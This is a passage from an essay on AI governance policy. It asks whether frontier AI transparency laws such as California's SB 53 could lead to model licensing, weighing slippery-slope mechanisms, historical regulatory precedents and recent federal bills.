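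If the same holds for AI laws, people should find the slope more believable when it starts from New York's filing than from California's duty to publish, because the filing is already a condition of operating, which makes it more like a license. But the experiments measured what students find convincing, which is only loosely related to what legislatures do. How convincing people find the argument also depends on who makes it. *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change* (Haigh, Wood and Stewart, 2016) reports that listeners infer a speaker's attitudes from a slippery slope argument and are more persuaded when it fits what they already know of those attitudes.

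*And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies on who is most prone to slippery-slope thinking. One of them, according to PsyPost, used ChatGPT to classify more than 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit. Slippery-slope reasoning was more common in conservative communities, and comments that used it tended to get more upvotes. The philosophical essay *Living on a Slippery Slope* criticizes these arguments for sounding suggestive even when the details are vague or absent. Here, the details are the mechanisms by which a reporting duty could become a license.

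### Reports make licensing cheaper

Volokh illustrates his cost mechanism with street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30% vote no because of the price. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% and fails, while a proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60% even though no voter has changed their mind about surveillance.

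Transparency laws create some of what a licensing agency would need, including a legal definition of who is covered, an office with staff and files, and a record of incidents. A legislature that wanted licensing in 2030 could amend an existing law instead of writing a new one.

Some people welcome this. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) restates a July 2023 proposal by Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly for a national registry of frontier models. Developers would have to tell the government each model's parameter count, the computing power used, the amount and sources of data, the tests they ran, and what they know about the model's capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test, and the information would stay confidential. Hadfield argues that a government needs this information before it can regulate.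 She would set the registration threshold at the point where officials' knowledge runs out, which may be well below the point where models become dangerous. She hopes the registry will be the "seed crystal" for any agencies that the evidence later justifies.

Under Hadfield's proposal, commercial buyers would also face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check that a new hire may legally work. Because every buyer would have to check a model's registration, suspending it could "rapidly halt deployment of a model", so she describes registration as an off-switch. Her proposal begins as a disclosure rule, but the power to cancel a registration is close to a licensing power, even if officials turn nobody away at the start.

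New York's registration office can't remove a company from the list. Developers must file, but their customers don't have to check that they have. A later legislature could add a removal power and a duty to check in a couple of clauses, and this is the most plausible form of the cost mechanism.

But the reports mostly supply the easier parts of a licensing system. The harder part is a standard for what counts as safe enough, along with people who can apply it to each new model without intolerable delay. Hadfield herself writes that the complexity and speed of AI make it "almost impossible to specify in any detail" what developers should have to do. Several years of reading safety frameworks might help officials write such a standard, or convince them that they can't. Volokh allows for both outcomes, since a modest program that fails can make voters more skeptical of a bigger one.

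The mechanism also requires people who would support licensing if not for the cost of setting it up. In the camera example, they are 18% of voters. Opponents of AI licensing in 2023 mostly objected to delay and to official control over technology, and already having an office and a filing system would not have resolved either objection.

### The lighter rule could disappoint

Some voters prefer no law to a strict one, but prefer a strict law to one that everybody ignores. Volokh calls the result an "enforcement need" slippery slope and uses a marijuana ban as his example. He supposes that changing the law takes 55% of the vote. A harshly enforced ban would get only 50% if someone proposed it at the outset, but a mild ban would pass with 60%. If people then ignored the mild ban, the voters who can't stand to see a law ignored would switch to supporting harsh enforcement, which would also pass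 with 60%.

Under a transparency law, a developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework risks a fine, so the legally safest framework promises little. In a similar example from Rizzo and Whitman, a cap on retail prices leads suppliers to produce less, and consumers who can't find the goods then vote to control the price of the suppliers' inputs too. If frameworks grow vaguer every year, some legislators who never wanted a transparency law may come to prefer a demanding law to one that requires little of substance.

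Before turning to licensing, lawmakers could still set minimum contents for a framework, raise the fines or require an audit, as Illinois has. Disappointment with disclosure makes some stricter rule more likely, but a license is only one option, and companies would fight it hardest.

### Laws can change attitudes

Most people know little about frontier AI and have no time to learn. Volokh thinks people in this position reasonably treat the law itself as evidence. Someone who has never studied peyote may infer that it is dangerous because it is illegal, reasoning that Congress probably asked experts. He cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers mentioned that Congress had enacted them.

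He expects the effect to be strongest where voters have no firm views, see the subject as complex and trust the lawmakers. The first two conditions fit AI well. When a statute defines "catastrophic risk" and makes companies report on it, the public can see that serious people believe in the risk. Someone who believes the risk is real may find a license easier to accept later.

But *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, The Volokh Conspiracy's reprint of part of the article, points out that what people learn from a law depends on what they think its reasons were. SB 53 lets a company release a model the same morning it publishes the risks. A voter could infer that experts looked at the danger and decided publication was enough. Reassuring incident digests would strengthen that impression, and a frightening one could destroy it in a day. So the law's effect on attitudes depends heavily on what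 the reports contain, and disclosure gives the public accurate information whether that helps or hurts the case for licensing.

### Small amendments attract little notice

People have limited attention and save it for big changes. Journalists do too, and Volokh observes that they are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series than the first. Opponents of a small change also risk looking like fanatics. A determined group can therefore achieve a large change through a series of small ones.

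New York's filing shows how this might go. The following amendments are imaginary:

1. The office requires every disclosure statement to include the developer's latest safety-test results.
2. The legislature requires an updated statement thirty days before each release.
3. The office may return an incomplete statement, and the thirty days then start again.
4. A statement counts as incomplete while the office has unanswered questions about safety.

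After the fourth amendment, a developer can't lawfully release a model until the office is satisfied, so New York in effect requires a license, though none of the amendments uses the word. A sponsor could present each amendment as a fix to the one before. The office might be able to make the first change by rule, without a vote.

This is probably the most realistic route from a state transparency law to licensing, but it depends on small changes passing without much opposition. That happens when the people they hurt are scattered and busy. The companies that New York's filing covers are few and rich, and they pay lobbyists to read amendments. A company racing its rivals would treat a thirty-day wait before each release as an emergency, even though most voters would see it as a minor procedural matter. Lobbyists had enough influence to narrow SB 53's coverage, and they would have a much stronger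 reason to fight the second amendment on this list.

### New interests could form

A law can also change who has power. Volokh's simplest example is a new agency, whose employees have an interest in its growth. He also shows how a law can shrink the group that would oppose the next one. Suppose half of voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favor it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 52.5% against. If burdensome safety classes then reduce gun owners to 40% of voters, the ban wins with 53%, although neither group has changed its views.

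Frontier AI laws create some of the same interests. New York's office will have staff, and because developers pay its costs, the legislature can enlarge it without raising taxes. From 2028, Illinois will have auditors who earn their living from the audit requirement. A large developer that has already paid for a compliance department might welcome a license that kept smaller rivals out.

The laws do much less to shrink the opposition to licensing. Their heaviest duties spare start-ups, so they shouldn't drive out many of the firms that would have most to fear from licensing. Companies that have adapted to disclosure also have a reason to defend it against a heavier burden. Auditors benefit from more audits, but a licensing agency that tested models itself might put them out of business.

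### Victories create momentum

Legislators rarely know how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they judge a movement's strength by whether it has been winning. After the US House passed the Brady gun-control bill in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that the gun lobby's stranglehold on Congress was broken. Volokh reads such claims as signals to other legislators that they can safely support the next bill.

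He concludes that it can be rational to oppose a modest proposal if its supporters want something more radical and a win would make them look stronger. An accelerationist could apply this rule to SB 53, particularly since Anthropic, one of its backers, now wants the government to be able to block releases. But the bill's backers wanted many different things, and their win was not a win for licensing. Legislators elsewhere saw a governor veto SB 1047 and sign the weaker SB 53. They then saw New York drop its ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. Anyone judging political strength by that record would conclude that disclosure requirements pass more easily than heavier duties.

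Winning can also weaken a movement. Volokh notes that donations to anti-alcohol groups fell sharply after Prohibition began, partly because prominent supporters thought they had already won. The losing side may raise more money because it feels threatened.

### The chance of licensing with and without the law

All five of Volokh's main mechanisms could operate on frontier AI, but each faces an opposing force. A critic who uses them to argue about SB 53 has to estimate how much the law changes the chance of licensing. That change is usually much smaller than the total chance of licensing once the law exists, because the federal government could impose licensing whatever the states do.

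Suppose the chance of licensing by 2035 is 30% without transparency laws and 35% with them (both numbers are invented). The laws then add only five percentage points, though a critic could correctly say that the chance of licensing with them is 35%.

Now suppose the laws lower the chance of licensing to 25%. This could happen if reports calmed people's fears, or if disclosure satisfied moderates who would otherwise have campaigned for licensing. Volokh also mentions that blocking a modest measure can enrage the public and lead to a drastic one. If an AI disaster struck a state that had just voted down a disclosure bill, its legislators might go beyond disclosure and require licenses.

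The next step is to weigh the change in probability. Put the harm of licensing at 100 units and the benefit of disclosure, after subtracting the cost of compliance, at 8. The law is worth having if

benefit of disclosure > (chance with the law − chance without it) × harm of licensing

| Invented case | Without the law | With the law | Expected harm from the slope | Benefit of disclosure | Net value of the law |
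|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law makes licensing likelier | 30% | 35% | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| The law makes licensing less likely | 30% | 25% | −5 | 8 | +13 |

Using the 35% alone would give an expected harm of 35 units and make the law look much worse than it is. With the correct figure of 5, the law comes out slightly ahead. But if disclosure is worth only 2 units, or if licensing would do more than 160 units of harm, a five-point rise is enough reason to oppose the law. So the slippery-slope objection can succeed even when the law makes licensing only slightly more likely, provided the critic thinks licensing would be a disaster or disclosure achieves very little.

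In the second case, someone who opposes licensing should support the transparency law even if the reports are worthless, because the law lowers their expected harm by 5 units. The signs reverse for a safety advocate who thinks licensing would do good, so making licensing more likely counts in the law's favor. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about SB 53 because they disagree about whether licensing is good.

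A critic might defend the five points by describing a chain of events that leads from a transparency law to licensing. Suppose the legislature lets officials see test results before release (50% likely), then lets them delay a release (40%), then lets them refuse one (40%), and the rule survives the courts and federal preemption (50%). Each step is fairly easy to imagine, but the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4%. If licensing would have arrived anyway in 30% of those cases, the chain adds 2.8 points and raises the total from 30% to 32.8%. To reach 35%, all four steps would have to happen about 7% of the time.

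Skeptics can misuse this arithmetic too. Each percentage has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and according to slippery slope theory, early steps make later ones easier. Raising the last three chances to 60%, 60% and 70% would raise the chance of the whole chain by almost nine points, to 12.6%. The critic can also fairly include the chances of any other routes to licensing, but has to subtract the calming effects of disclosure.

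Nobody can estimate any of these figures to within five points, so theory alone can't show whether transparency laws make licensing more or less likely. History can't easily show it either, because it is hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the second would have come anyway. For that reason, Volokh mostly used hypotheticals, though he had wanted to illustrate his mechanisms with case studies. He mentions the federal income tax, whose top rate rose from 2% in the 1890s to 91% in the 1950s, only as a possible example.

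## Did disclosure duties turn into licensing in other fields and countries?

Disclosure duties have sometimes turned into licensing, but less often than the famous cases suggest. American drug makers and Chinese chatbot companies started under lighter duties and now need official approval before offering a new product to the public. Securities law, toxic-release reporting and the rules on dietary supplements have lasted for decades without turning into licensing. Where licensing did follow, much of the pressure for it came from a disaster, a trade lobby or a government that already wanted control, so it is hard to tell how much the first law contributed.

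### Drugs and chemicals in the United States

People who call for an AI regulator, or warn against one, often have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. The agency began with a law about honest labels, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The Act banned adulterated and misbranded products, but companies did not have to submit anything before selling a drug, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows 2006), an article in the FDA's magazine. To take a drug off the market, the government had to prove that its label was false and misleading.

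False claims about whether a drug worked were hard to prosecute. In 1910 the government seized a worthless cancer treatment, but the Supreme Court then ruled that the law did not cover such claims. Congress extended the law to them in 1912, but only where the government could prove intent to defraud. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, later went to trial for selling an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes remedy. Prosecutors produced death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for Barlett.

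The FDA used these failures to campaign for a new law. According to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, the agency put Barlett's remedy in an exhibit with a deadly radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, all of which were legal. A reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". A senator introduced a bill in 1933, and it remained in Congress for five years.

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new sulfa drug without testing it. The solvent was chemically related to antifreeze, and 107 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress required manufacturers to apply to the FDA and show that a drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not act in time, the application counted as approved. *Certified Safe* (2024), which compares frontier AI with the 1930s drug industry, puts the limit at 60 days.

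The 1938 law let the FDA block a drug but did not require its express approval, although the manufacturer already had the burden of proof. The law became a licensing requirement in 1962. That year, newspapers reported that FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. In Western Europe, thousands of women who took it had babies with malformations. Congress then required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA expressly approved it.

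The 1906 law plausibly helped bring about the 1938 one, because it gave the government an agency that could see where the law failed and wanted more power. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes officials who worked to exploit opportunities to expand their influence. But the requirement to prove safety before sale seems to have come from the poisonings. The main pre-1937 demands listed in the FDA's history include food standards, factory inspections and a ban on false health claims, but not prior review of new drugs. Without the 1906 law, the 107 deaths would probably still have moved Congress to act, but it would have had no agency to give the job to and no bill ready to amend.

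The 1962 amendments owe more to the 1938 act, the law they amended. Kelsey could hold back thalidomide because that act let the FDA object to a drug application, and publicity about her decision helped Congress go further and require FDA approval for new drugs. If AI followed the same pattern, a power to block releases would be a much bigger step toward licensing than a duty to publish, because a single well-judged refusal could persuade the public that officials should have to approve every model.

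US chemicals law also moved from requiring advance notice to requiring an agency decision. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and it could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The 2016 amendments made the company wait until the EPA had reached a decision about the chemical's risks. The change took forty years, and no single disaster like the one in 1937 prompted it. But the chemicals law had a waiting period from the start, while California, New York and Illinois have none for AI models, so it offers little evidence about how a field moves from publication to a waiting period.

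### Interior designers

Interior design is a well-documented case of people using a light rule to get a heavier one. Each state makes its own law, so researchers can compare the states that adopted the light rule with those that didn't.

The first step was a title law, which lets anyone design interiors but allows only people with the required education, experience and exam results to use a title such as "registered interior designer". A title law isn't a disclosure duty, and it is already stricter than New York's filing for AI companies because officials can refuse the title to people who don't qualify.

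Dick Carpenter (2007) dated every state's interior design law in *Designing Cartels* and found that three of the four states that had ever licensed interior designers began with a title law. Alabama passed its title law in 1982 and required a license from 2001. Louisiana moved from a title law to a license between 1984 and 1999, and Florida between 1988 and 1994.

Louisiana's lawmakers moved to licensing through a series of amendments. They added regulations in 1990, a requirement for official seals on design documents in 1995 and a second protected title in 1997. Only five people testified before the Senate committee on the 1999 licensing amendment, probably because most of the designers it would affect hadn't heard of it. This is close to Volokh's prediction about small changes that attract little notice. Alabama's designers had to fight much harder. Their allies introduced licensing bills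 every year from 1996 and won in 2001, after the chairman of the Senate Rules Committee refused to let any other bill out of his committee until theirs passed.

The designers' own professional association was the main force behind these laws, and it often wanted licensing first and settled for a title law. *Designing Cartels Through Censorship* (Carpenter and Ross, 2008) recounts how a licensing bill failed in Missouri, Oklahoma and New Jersey, and a title law passed several years later in each state. After a licensing bill died in New Hampshire in 2007, the president of the coalition behind it wrote to her members that they might seek a title law first and then "move inconspicuously toward a practice act within a few years". A practice act is a licensing law. A similar letter from the sponsors of SB 53 would be strong evidence that they intended licensing all along.

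Both Carpenter and his co-author worked for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues states over occupational licensing. *Rebuttal of the Report by the Institute for Justice Entitled Designing Cartels* (2008), in the *Journal of Interior Design*, pointed to the institute's lawsuits against the laws in New Mexico and Texas. But the dates in Carpenter's table are public record, and his conclusion that title laws are a first step toward licensing seems stronger than those dates justify.

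In his table, 21 states began with a title law alone, and three of them (14%) later required a license. Among the other 29 states and the District of Columbia, Nevada and the District (7%) required a license without first passing a title law. Licensing was therefore about twice as common where a title law came first, as would be expected if title laws led to licensing. But only five places required a license, and the states with title laws are presumably those where designers lobbied hardest.

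Two of the three interior design licenses that grew out of title laws didn't last. Alabama's supreme court struck down its licensing law in 2007, and Florida replaced its license with a voluntary certificate, according to the Florida Senate's *2020 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2020). By 2022, only Louisiana, Nevada and the District of Columbia still licensed interior designers, according to the Institute for Justice's *Interior Designer Licensing*. So one of the 21 places that started with a title law still had a license, compared with two of the 30 that didn't. Even the Institute for Justice's *New Mexico Interior Design* says the campaign for licenses met with "very limited success".

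Designers also asked for licensing themselves because it would have kept out their competitors, a motive that AI companies mostly lack. Most AI companies have resisted needing permission, though Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023.

### China's algorithm filing

China is the closest precedent, and it moved much faster than the American cases. From 1 March 2022, companies had to file their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilize people. From 15 August 2023, less than eighteen months later, generative AI services needed a security assessment before public release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives both dates and says that China had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

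The Chinese term for this procedure, *beian*, means putting something on file. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, conclude that it works as approval before sale. A company submits an assessment of its own security. For a large model, it also submits its data-labeling rules, blocked keyword lists and test questions. Local officials consult with the company in several rounds and test the model. A company that completes the process gets a number, and it is illegal to offer the service without one. Some app stores reject apps without a number. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public in 2023 only after filing and getting the government's approval, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024).

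Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing, which officials seem to have added in practice. This part of the system is therefore close to de facto licensing. An accelerationist could reasonably compare it with New York's requirement to provide "all the information required by the office", which also gives officials a lot of discretion. The main difference is that New York's law doesn't require a developer to wait for a number. If the office held up a complete statement, the developer could take it to court.

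The first filing rule clearly made the later ones easier, a very strong example of Volokh's cost mechanism. Regulators kept the same online portal and added forms for new kinds of algorithm, then rules for generated images and video, then rules for chatbots, and in 2025 a duty to label AI-generated content. Pi and colleagues borrow the term "regulatory scaffolding" for this process. By November 2025 the registry had 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organizations, and nearly nine in ten entries were for generative AI.

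It is much less clear that the filing rule made anyone want to control chatbots. Chinese agencies used *beian* in other fields long before they applied it to algorithms, and officials planned from 2021 to use it to find and punish illegal conduct. A government with those aims would probably have found a way to require approval for chatbots without the 2022 rule. It is also hard to know how strict the approval is. Pi and colleagues studied the published rules and the registry but could not observe how officials check what companies submit.

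Britain started an algorithm register at about the same time, and it has remained a disclosure rule. It covers the government's own algorithms, not those of private companies. Publishing was voluntary from 2021 and became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but nobody reviews the entries, and a department that doesn't publish one can still use its algorithm. In 2022, two police forces published an entry for a tool that predicts domestic abuse and promised an impact assessment before using it. Three years later, they had not added the assessment to the entry or updated it to say that the project was on hold.

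China and Britain had similar policies on paper but got very different results. Some of the difference is because the British government was regulating itself. But a list of algorithms also doesn't by itself create an approval system like China's, which depends on officials who can refuse a company and a government that wants them to.

### Fields that kept to disclosure

American securities law came close to licensing in 1933, but Congress chose disclosure instead. Many states already let officials refuse a share offering they thought unsound. President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the federal government should not seem to vouch for new securities. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register an offering before selling it to the public, but federal officials check whether the information is complete and accurate, not whether the shares are a good investment.

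By default, a registration takes effect twenty days after the company files it, but companies usually delay that date until the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) finish commenting. This is a mild form of de facto licensing that developed under a disclosure law. But after more than ninety years, SEC staff still review only the disclosures.

*What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of a book on American disclosure laws, describes the field's many disasters in that time. In the late 1960s, share prices collapsed at merged companies that had used creative accounting to make their earnings look better. Congress responded by making buyers disclose large takeover offers, and the SEC required companies to report results for each product line. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, which required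 more accurate reporting. Each time, the law got stricter without giving officials the power to decide which shares people could buy.

Toxic pollution reporting has a similar history. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and two years later Congress required American manufacturers to report how much of certain chemicals they released, in what became the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturers and President Reagan's EPA opposed the requirement, and the resulting compromise covered few chemicals and let companies estimate their figures. The government later extended the requirement to originally exempt industries, partly because companies that had already cut their pollution asked for this. It is still a reporting duty forty years later, but factories also need pollution permits under other laws, so there was less reason to turn it into a license.

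Dietary supplements show how much lobbying can affect whether an industry is licensed. The FDA regulates both supplements and drugs, and both come as pills. But health-food stores and supplement makers lobbied so hard in the early 1990s that Congress put supplements under separate, less restrictive rules, even though little was known about their risks. The FDA has the power to license drugs, but since 1994 companies have been able to sell most supplements without its approval.

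### How disclosure laws usually change

The best evidence beyond such examples is in *Full Disclosure* (2007), the book that contains the chapter on sustainability. Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen of them American, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

They would expect most disclosure laws to weaken. Legislators tend to pass them in a crisis, and then the public loses interest. The cost falls on a few companies, which have a strong reason to keep lobbying, while the benefit is spread over millions of people who each have little reason to. A disclosure law tends to get stronger only if some of the companies come to benefit from it, or if the people who use the information organize.

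Two of their cases turned out very differently. In 1990 Washington State passed a law on telling communities about released sex offenders, a group with very little political influence. The legislature strengthened it six times between 1994 and 2005, eventually requiring even hotel owners to warn their other guests. Labor unions have a lot of political influence, and a 1959 law that made them report their finances to their members hardly changed until 2003. Until 2000, members who wanted to see the reports had to visit a government reading room or pay for copies by mail.

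Frontier AI companies are more like the unions in this respect, so on this theory their disclosure duties should erode. But there are signs of both conditions for growth. Anthropic backed SB 53 and wanted more detail from developers, and safety organizations are an organized group of users of the disclosed information. Some food companies came to support national nutrition labels to avoid following a different standard in each state, and AI companies also give this as a reason for wanting a federal law.

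Fung and colleagues measured whether a disclosure policy covered more information, became more accurate and gained more users, all of which can happen without licensing. Policies on corporate finance, mortgage lending and school report cards improved on all three measures. The chapter describes no case of any of the fifteen American policies turning into a licensing system. Licensing would make no sense for some of them, such as terrorist threat alerts, but would make sense for others, such as workplace chemicals.

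### The cases side by side

| Case | First duty | Where it stands | Years between | What drove the later steps | Did the first law help cause a license? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Honest labels (1906) | Approval before sale since 1962 | 56 | Poisonings in 1937; thalidomide | Partly, by creating an agency that wanted more power |
| US chemicals | 90 days' notice (1976) | EPA decision before manufacture since 2016 | 40 | No single event | Probably, because the notice system was already there |
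| Interior designers in 21 states | Title laws (from 1982) | Three required a license; one still did in 2022 | 6 to 19 | Lobbying by designers | Probably in those three |
| China | Algorithm filing (2022) | Assessment before release since 2023 | Under 2 | Chatbots; a state that wanted control | Yes for the means, doubtful for the motive |
| UK public sector | Voluntary register (2021) | Mandatory for central government, no approval | None | Government policy | No license |
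| US securities | Registration and disclosure (1933) | Fuller disclosure | None | Market crashes and fraud | No license |
| US toxic releases | Yearly reports (1986) | Reports from more industries | None | Pressure from users and some companies | No license |
| US dietary supplements | Light rules without approval (1994) | Most still sold without approval | None | Lobbying by the industry | No license |

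Four of the eight fields in the table moved at least part of the way from disclosure to licensing, but this doesn't mean that a new disclosure law has a 50% chance of doing the same, because the cases people remember aren't representative. The FDA is well known because it became so powerful, while labeling laws that never led to licensing get little attention.

The true rate is probably far lower. *Full Disclosure* counts 133 disclosure policies of this kind that the federal government alone adopted from 1996 to 2005, according to The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*. Even if four of those had since become licensing systems, the rate would be 3%. Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to all 133.

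Even if few disclosure laws led to licensing, they could still make it more likely. Governments often choose disclosure where other tools won't work (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013, *Targeting Transparency*). If a legislature requires disclosure because it lacks the votes or the knowledge for anything stronger, licensing was unlikely there to begin with. The law might raise the chance of licensing from 1% to 3%, which would still look low. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar fields with and without a disclosure law. The interior design figures are about the only ones here that allow this comparison, and they are too small to support a conclusion.

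### Disasters, speed and the number of companies

Disasters make the history even harder to interpret. The poisonings of 1937 came after the 1906 law, but the law didn't cause them, and they would have created pressure for a stricter law even without it. Disasters can also lead to more disclosure rather than licensing, as Bhopal and Enron did. One reason may be that investors can protect themselves if they have accurate information, whereas a parent in 1937 could not have judged a solvent from its name on a label. A catastrophe caused by AI would be more like the 1937 poisonings, because most of the victims would probably never have chosen to use the model. The public might then demand prior approval whether or not the state had a transparency law.

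An earlier law can still influence what happens after a disaster, because legislators in a hurry build on what already exists. In 1938, Congress had an agency and a five-year-old bill. After an AI disaster, California's legislators would have SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom before SB 53 passed, argues that early policy choices can have lasting effects on how governance develops. The report presents this as a reason to design the first rules carefully, but an accelerationist could cite it as a reason not to pass any.

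The American precedents are also very slow by the standards of AI. Drug law took 32 years to go from requiring honest labels to letting regulators block drugs, and another 24 to require a license. At that pace, AI licensing would begin in the 2080s. China took less than two years, but its regulators could issue new rules without a vote in a contested legislature. A US state would likely fall in between, but these cases don't narrow the range much.

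AI also differs in that the laws cover few companies, which helps the companies resist licensing but would also make it cheaper to run. The FDA's drug center had more than 2,200 employees in 2006 and oversaw about 11,000 drugs. An agency that licensed only frontier models would have a handful of applicants and perhaps a few dozen models a year, so the size of the task would not easily deter a legislature that wanted one.

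## Have frontier AI bills grown stricter since the first transparency law?

Frontier AI bills have grown stricter since SB 53, which made developers publish and report but gave officials no way to stop a model. The next year Illinois added outside audits, and by November 2026 members of both parties in Congress were proposing emergency powers to shut models down. None of the main federal proposals is a licensing bill yet, because none would make every developer wait for permission before a release.

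Several proposals from 2023 and 2024 were also stricter than SB 53, so strictness fell before it rose, with SB 53 near the low point. Some of the apparent escalation since then is a return to ideas that California had already debated and dropped.

### Before SB 53

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI created the first American duty to report on frontier models. It used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make companies tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting weights, and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Congress had turned it into anything stricter. The three state laws still use the 10^26 threshold.

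Some members of Congress already wanted more than Biden's order. Two weeks after it, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI accountability bill (U.S. Senate, 2023). Another Senate bill from the same two-year Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips, and rented computing power. Neither bill passed.

California's SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced in early 2024, went further than any frontier law a state has enacted since. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test a model before release, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the means to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On the ladder, the bill is a binding standard, not a license. Even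 so, The Hill reported that several prominent California Democrats in Congress had concerns about it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill ignored how risky a system's use was and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (Governor of California, 2024). That can't have been his whole reason, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also picks out models by size.

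### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

SB 53 dropped most of what made SB 1047 strict. The only item under "Safety" in the signing announcement from the Governor of California (2025) is a channel for reporting incidents.

New York then made its RAISE bill less strict by replacing the binding standard with a registration requirement. Illinois moved toward stricter regulation by adding yearly audits.

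The Illinois audits may be weaker than their place on the ladder suggests. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies catastrophic AI risk, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the companies choose and pay their own auditors. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and he doubts that Illinois has the staff to prevent it.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

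On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required safety frameworks and incident reports from the companies SB 53 covers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

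The draft's strictest requirement was an audit in which licensed private companies would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to make that judgment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would have become a regulator with $100 million a year and the power to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. But Bullock noted that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its files might not have had to act on the findings.

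Seven weeks later the same two sponsors, with four colleagues, introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, and this one had a power to block. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use by finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on that power:

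- A provisional order lasts 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination.
- A final order lasts 90 days, needs a written finding, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a fresh one.
- The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
- Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully is a crime.

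If a final order immediately follows a provisional one, the Secretary could keep a model off the market for 135 days before having to make a second full finding. But the bill is still one step less strict than licensing, because developers can legally release a model until the Secretary acts, and the government bears the burden of proof.

The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers of AI models rather than the developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be the first general test of acceptable risk for frontier models in federal law. Verifiers would have a strong reason to be strict, because a verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to fail that test, unless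 it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it.

An accelerationist could reasonably see the beginnings of a private licensing system here, but the sponsors' summary doesn't require developers to get the verifier's approval before releasing a model. The closest thing to such a requirement is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which directs Commerce to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". If officials read that clause broadly, they could use a bad assessment to make a developer fix a model. If they also made the developer hold the model back until it was fixed, the result would be very close to a license.

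The bill is narrower than SB 53 in one respect that matters for the objection. Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but it could not lower them. Chilson had predicted that coverage would spread to smaller firms, and under this bill officials could only shrink it. (The starting thresholds do catch one kind of company that escapes SB 53's heavier duties. A laboratory that spent $1 billion of its investors' money over three years and earned just over $50 million would count as a large developer.)

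The bills introduced that summer varied in strictness. On 25 June, another House bill proposed only that developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). On 23 July, the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and his cosponsors introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. His aim was to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

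### The proposals of autumn 2026

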